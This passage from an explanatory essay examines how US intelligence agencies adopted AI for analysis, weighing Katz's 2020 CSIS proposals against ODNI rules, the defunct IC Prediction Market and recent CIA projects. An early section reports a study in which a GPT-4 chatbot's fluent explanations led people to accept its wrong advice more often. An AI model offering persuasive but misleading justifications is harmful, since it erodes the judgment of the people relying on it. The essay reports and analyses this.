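| GPT-4 chatbot | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 62 |

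People who saw explanations agreed with the AI more often, including when it was wrong. When the AI gave bad advice, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 57 percent of the time if they saw no explanation and 11 percent of the time if they used the GPT-4 chatbot. The GPT-4 group took almost three times as long as the group that saw no explanation, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

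People who felt they understood the system better also tended to over-rely on it, though this is a correlation. Their sense of understanding was not always justified. The GPT-4 group had a less accurate idea of which factors drove the predictions than the other groups that were given explanations. He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth," in which people who hear a plausible account of how something works overestimate how well they understand it.

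Most participants had no background in machine learning, and none had an analyst's reasons to be suspicious. Each saw only about three wrong predictions, so the individual scores are noisy, and the researchers added the GPT-4 group after they had registered their plan for the study. Trained analysts might do better. Still, the result is awkward for Katz, who treats explainability as a condition of trust. The explanations told people what had influenced the model's prediction, but that isn't evidence that the applicant would repay. A tool that shows an intelligence analyst the intercepts behind a claim is more useful to her than one that produces a fluent account of how it reached the claim.

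### Trust without transparency

Some philosophers think transparency is the wrong thing to ask for. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that trust has never depended on it, since people trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. He compares using an opaque system to handling a dog. An owner often trusts her dog more than an animal psychologist would because she is familiar with it, although the psychologist knows far more about why dogs behave as they do. Similarly, people can come to regard an opaque system as capable and reliable if it keeps working as intended under many different test conditions. Wood isn't against explanations, but he thinks a system that gives bad ones may lose more trust than a system that gives none.

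Wood writes mainly about military systems. His argument applies well to triage, where an analyst sees hundreds of alerts and soon learns which ones waste her time. It is harder to apply to strategic judgments, because civil wars are rare and an agency may never find out why a president refused to negotiate, so analysts have few chances to learn when the model goes wrong. An analyst also has trouble passing on her familiarity with a tool. A dog handler can act on her feel for the dog, but an analyst cannot cite a feeling under Directive 203, and she has to persuade a reader who has never used the tool.

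### Too much trust

Katz worries mostly that analysts will trust machines too little. Generative AI has made trusting them too much a more serious danger, because it can influence an analyst before she has a finding to check. Suppose she asks a chatbot what might explain a president's refusal to negotiate, and it offers three hypotheses, all about his domestic rivals. She tests each one carefully against the reporting, cites her sources and picks the best. Every sentence in her paper may be sound, but if a foreign government has promised him troops, the paper won't consider that explanation, and a reviewer won't discover the omission by checking her citations.

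Deadlines add to the pressure, and a chatbot's tidy list of hypotheses is both quick and legible. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, usually without causing an immediate error.

The chatbot's explanations are little help here, since it could produce a plausible justification for each of the three hypotheses. The analyst would do better to write down her own list of hypotheses before she asks. If she also saves her question with the answer, a reviewer can see how she framed the problem.

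### What analysts must disclose

Avril Haines, a former co-chair of the CSIS task force, signed the AI directive on January 17, 2025, in her last days as Director of National Intelligence. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. Agencies can withhold the notice for operational or security reasons or to protect sources and methods. Staff remain accountable for any analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to challenge and reject its recommendations. ODNI also requires agencies to keep outputs traceable to inputs "to the maximum extent practicable," a much milder requirement than Katz's demand that analysts know an algorithm's logic.

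The notice rule has gaps. It covers "IC data" and does not mention finished analysis, though an AI-drafted paper would presumably count. It gives no test for "substantially," so it is unclear whether an analyst who took her hypotheses from a chatbot but wrote every word herself would have to disclose using it. ODNI also exempts free public AI tools from most of the directive, including this rule, if agencies use them lawfully, without modification, and on the same terms as everyone else.

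It is also unclear who enforces the directive. It makes the intelligence community's chief AI officer accountable for carrying it out, but Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reported in July that outsiders could not say whether anyone held the job. The House bill would establish the post in law. The Senate's version would have the chief AI officer review the policies for labeling intelligence that AI has generated or modified, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The Senate's version would also require labels on AI outputs that inform lethal targeting.

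The same Senate bill would write the standards of Directive 203 into law. It would require most all-source products to include a section on their tradecraft, covering sources, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives and any change in the analytic line. That section would be a natural place to describe what a machine contributed. But the bill exempts everything written for the President's Daily Brief and products of fewer than 300 words, which could include many of the short updates that Katz wanted software to draft.

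## What did Katz ask the agencies to do, and what have they done?

In the CSIS brief, Katz suspects that analysts themselves may be the greatest barrier to AI in analysis, for several reasons. Many analysts lack the digital skills to use the tools or to explain the results to policymakers, who often know even less. Their managers tend to change posts every two or three years, so they have little reason to spend time and goodwill on a multiyear project that may fail. Many tools bring no clear "mission gain," and analysts are offered so many that they may see no value in any. Analysts also trust their established methods, which they regard as the best in the world.

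Only the last of these is a complaint about analysts' attitudes. Weak skills call for training, managers respond to their incentives, and an analyst who rejects a tool that doesn't help her is being sensible. CSIS nevertheless made the complaint more strongly in its final report, naming culture rather than technology as the primary obstacle.

Slow purchasing and security checks caused some of the delay. In CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), John Ratcliffe said that the agency used to take up to 24 months to buy a new piece of technology for general use, and at least nine more to check its security. The whole process often took three years or more.

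### A forecasting tool that few analysts used

The IC Prediction Market, an earlier project, comes close to a test of Katz's diagnosis. ODNI and the intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, launched it on the classified network in 2010. Officers used points to trade contracts that paid out if an event happened, such as a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date. If a contract that paid 100 points was trading at 60, the implied chance of the event was about 60 percent.

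According to Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, the market drew an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, and these were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence products had ever cited the market.

Samotin and colleagues asked 25 national security professionals how to turn such experiments into permanent programs, and sorted the answers by the obstacle each implied. Fifteen pointed to bureaucratic politics, such as analysts' lack of career incentives to use the forecasts. Fourteen pointed to a lack of interest in numerical probabilities, and twelve to ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were. Only two mentioned the lack of transparency, although the market gave a number with no reasoning.

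These answers support Katz's view that institutions were a bigger obstacle than technology. They fit less well with his claim that analysts can't use a finding nobody can explain, though the interviewees all knew about crowd forecasting and so may have been unusually comfortable with unexplained numbers. The answers also shift some of the blame from analysts to the officials they serve, since an analyst gains little by supplying probabilities that officials don't want.

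The market also lacked an owner. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's long-range assessments, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was not a research agency's job. Funding expired in 2020. In January 2021, the CSIS final report still recommended a quarterly product based on the market, assuming its "continued successful operation." By October 2022, the market was no longer running.

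### Retrain the analysts or replace them?

Katz thought the agencies had to train their existing staff in digital skills, without neglecting languages and regional knowledge, because they could not solve the problem by hiring. They recruit few people, and slowly, and few of their staff leave. He quotes Joseph Gartin, a former chief learning officer at the CIA, who said that the workforce of the future "is already here." By 2030, some of the analysts of 2020 would be managers, and many would still be analysts.

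The remark comes from Gartin (2019), *The Future of Analysis*, an article in the CIA's journal that is otherwise less reassuring. Gartin imagines an analyst in 2030 whose digital assistant tells her that the country she covers is in recession, that a source she relied on was a fabricator, and that she can't have a bonus because her accuracy rating has slipped to 47 percent. The CIA in this scenario still depends on analysts, "but far fewer of them."

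Katz does not mention that prediction or list fear of losing one's job among his barriers. He probably should have listed it, because an analyst who had read Gartin would have a good reason to be slow to teach a machine her work.

The CIA's current leaders also want a smaller staff. Deputy Director Michael Ellis told a conference in September 2026 that he wanted the workforce in five years to be "elite," "minimal" and more technical, MeriTalk reported. He also said the agency was meeting its hiring goals and bringing in its largest class of operations officers in 20 years. Those officers recruit and run spies, so the figure doesn't show whether the CIA is replacing its analysts any faster than it did in 2020.

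Ratcliffe promised to train officers in the agency's new capabilities. But neither his published speech nor MeriTalk's account of Ellis's remarks gives figures for how many people have had AI training or how many jobs the CIA would cut to reach a "minimal" workforce. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how many analysts the CIA is retraining, as Katz wanted, and how many it plans to do without.

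### From five proposals to seven recommendations

The CSIS brief ends with five proposals:

- Treat open sources as a foundation of analysis alongside secret collection, and publish some finished analysis in unclassified form for readers such as police forces, companies and the public.
- Give higher priority to intelligence on foreign technology, especially AI, biotechnology and quantum computing.
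- Place data scientists in analytic units, and give engineers access to the analysts who will use their software.
- Let individual units choose and test tools, then spread what works.
- Teach policymakers how AI was used in a judgment, how much weight it carried, and how it affected the analysts' confidence.

Three months later, the CSIS final report made most of the brief's proposals more concrete in recommendations 9 to 15. The brief had devoted one of its five proposals to data scientists, but these seven recommendations mention them only as a resource for a new "Red Cell," a small team that would show colleagues what AI and open sources could do. The two recommendations on forecasting don't correspond to any of the brief's proposals. One of the task force's commissioners, Jason Matheny, had directed IARPA, which helped launch the prediction market.

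| Recommendation | Status | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Buy commercial AI to rank, summarize and sort reports | Partly done | Faster purchasing; AI models in officers' hands |
| 10. Set up an "AI-OSINT Red Cell" in the CIA's analysis directorate | Unclear | Not mentioned in the 2026 speeches |
| 11. Connect open sources to analysts' classified workspaces | Unclear | OSIRIS handles open sources, but its links to classified systems are unclear |
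| 12. Make foreign technology a core discipline, with specialists in country teams | Partly done | Technology reporting doubled; no word on country teams |
| 13. Add prediction-market forecasts to National Intelligence Council products | Not done as planned | The market closed |
| 14. Hold forecasting tournaments between people, AI models and combinations of both | Unclear | Outside groups run public contests |
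| 15. Train CIA analysts to explain AI's role to policymakers | Unclear | General training promised; this module not mentioned |

The agencies may have acted even where the answer is "unclear," since the CIA could easily have added a training module or set up a small team without announcing it.

Recommendation 14 would have been especially useful. It called for one team to work only from open sources, so that the agencies could compare its forecasts with those based mainly on secret information. Only an agency could run that test. In public contests, AI forecasters have almost caught up with professionals, but the contests can't measure how much secret information improves forecasts. That matters for Katz's claim that the agencies will keep an advantage over private firms.

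### What the CIA says it is doing

Ellis gave the fullest public account of the CIA's plans for AI in analysis on April 9, 2026, at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on technology and national security. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, he said that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also said that it had doubled its reporting on foreign technology.

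Ellis expects AI "coworkers" in all the agency's analytic platforms within a couple of years. They would flag trends, draft key judgments, edit for clarity, and check papers against tradecraft standards. Within a decade, he said, officers would manage teams of AI agents and treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner."

Katz had much of this in mind, but drafting key judgments, the main conclusions of a paper, goes further. He wanted software to draft routine updates and to test an analyst's conclusions. Ellis said that the coworker "won't do the thinking for our analysts." That will be true only if the analysts reach their own conclusions before they see its draft.

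Accounts differ on how much people contributed to the CIA's first AI-generated report. Politico's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report." Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said it was written without human involvement. But SCSP, which hosted the speech, called it "AI-assisted" in its *AI+Intelligence Summit*, and Defense One said only that the CIA had used AI to generate it.

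None of these accounts quotes Ellis calling the report autonomous, gives its subject or length, or says whether anyone checked it before it went out. The public descriptions fit either a machine-written digest of foreign news, the sort of product Katz wanted to automate in 2020, or an unsupervised assessment of a foreign leader's intentions, which would be a much bigger step.

More is known about OSIRIS, the CIA's chatbot for open-source material. According to Bajak (2024), in *Ex-tech CEO who now manages AI for the CIA*, the agency built it for the whole intelligence community and, as of May 2024, had disclosed no other large-scale use of a language model. OSIRIS does several of the jobs Katz set out, but it works on public sources, while much of the traffic that overwhelmed the 2020 analyst he describes was secret.

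### Buying tools and moving offices

Purchasing has changed more visibly. Ratcliffe said the CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months and had made nearly 400 in half a year. If that pace lasts, a manager who orders a tool could still be in her post when analysts learn whether it helps. Ratcliffe did not say how many of those acquisitions involved AI or analysis.

Recommendation 9 warned about the security and poor performance of commercial AI, but it did not cover the conditions that suppliers can set on how customers use their products. Analysts can lose even a tool that works well if the government and the supplier disagree about those conditions. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on using its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Defense One reported that the defense secretary then designated its products a supply chain risk,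 and that President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Without naming the company, Ellis said the CIA would not let "the whims of a single company" constrain it and was looking to use several vendors.

Ratcliffe also announced that the CIA has turned its Directorate of Digital Innovation into a Directorate of Mission Systems, which concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. The agency is also running what he called a "data sprint" to standardize data across the agency and make it easier to combine. This addresses the unconnected drives and databases that Katz complained about.

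The new directorate has no open-source duties. The CSIS task force might have welcomed that, since none of its commissioners thought the community's open-source center belonged inside one directorate of one agency. But Ratcliffe did not say who had taken over those duties, so it is hard to know whether open-source work has gained or lost standing at the CIA.

Other agencies have made open-source intelligence more visible in their organizations. An organization chart from ODNI (2025) includes an Open Source Intelligence Executive. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) set up an open-source center and has since merged it with its media exploitation organization, according to Federal News Network's *DIA consolidates open source, media exploitation organizations* (2026). An organization chart doesn't show whether analysts now give a local video the same weight as an intercept.

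The record on foreign technology is also mixed. The CIA says it has doubled its reporting, but recommendation 12 asked for specialists in country teams, and more reports don't mean more analysts who understand them. The Record's *CIA director quietly elevated agency's cyber espionage division* reports that the agency also closed its Transnational and Technology Mission Center in October 2025 and folded the work into other offices. That could have moved some specialists closer to the country teams, but The Record describes the center's role as finding technology that would help the CIA gather intelligence, which is different from analyzing other countries' technology.

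### One unit at a time?

Katz wanted leaders to build common infrastructure while individual units experimented. He expected counterterrorism teams to find AI useful sooner than most, and wanted other units to learn from the early adopters. The final report argued that one clear success would "recruit converts faster than any paper or speech."

By 2024, many managers had used their discretion to ban generative AI, severely limit it, or confine it to narrow jobs such as summarizing documents. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reports this finding from workshops that SCSP and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) held with experts in Washington and Canberra. It also found that people in analysis tended to see AI as "just another software tool" that existing procedures could handle.

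SCSP and ASPI accepted that worries about the tools' technical limits were "well-founded at present," but they wanted managers to plan for what the models would be able to do in three to five years. They recommended that managers break the whole analytic process into parts and automate what they could, including some of the review stage, where several people may check the same paper. They also wanted managers to set up teams of people and machines with their own rules and tradecraft standards.

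This exposes a weakness in Katz's approach. If adoption depends on individual units, it depends on their managers, whom he describes as short of time and wary of failure. If a cautious manager refuses, her unit will produce no success for others to copy. One unit's success may also be of little use to another. A counterterrorism team might use AI to find the courier who links two cells, but a political analyst would learn little from that about whether AI can help her work out why a president won't negotiate.

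Still, Katz's method has an advantage over the SCSP-ASPI plan, because a trial in one unit can show whether a tool saves time or catches reports that people miss. Katz thought analysts would not change their habits without such evidence. SCSP and ASPI asked managers to commit themselves before the evidence existed. The two groups were right that the models would improve quickly, but a better model can still be a poor fit for a particular job.

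The CIA now seems to be doing some of both. Running three hundred projects in a year looks like the experimentation Katz asked for, while putting AI coworkers in every analytic platform would be adoption across the agency. The accounts of Ellis's speech don't give the number of projects that worked well enough to spread. At the same event, according to SCSP, the DIA's chief AI officer warned that the community could no longer accept isolated projects that fail to scale. SCSP also described an arrangement in which technologists work directly with military commands and deliver tools such as ChatDIA in as little as three months. That is close to Katz's proposal to put technologists beside analysts, though it serves commanders.

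### Did the brief influence any of this?

Nothing in these sources shows that "The Analytic Edge" influenced the agencies. Neither Ratcliffe's speech nor the press accounts of Ellis's mention Katz or CSIS. Politico reported that Ellis presented the CIA's adoption of AI as a response to the White House's push for federal agencies to use it, and stressed the need to stay ahead of China.

The similarities are weak evidence of influence because many of the ideas were already in circulation. ODNI published its AI strategy in 2019, and in the same year Gartin urged the CIA to make data-driven analysis mainstream, reward accuracy, and keep training its staff throughout their careers. Katz quotes both the ODNI strategy and Gartin, so he and the CIA's later leaders could have taken the ideas from the same sources.

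Influence through people is more plausible. Haines co-chaired the task force until July 2020 and later signed the intelligence community's directive on AI, and Katz went on to advise the Pentagon on intelligence technology. Both could have brought the task force's ideas into government, but that doesn't show that they did. Once ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the CIA would have come under pressure to adopt something like it even if nobody there had read the brief.
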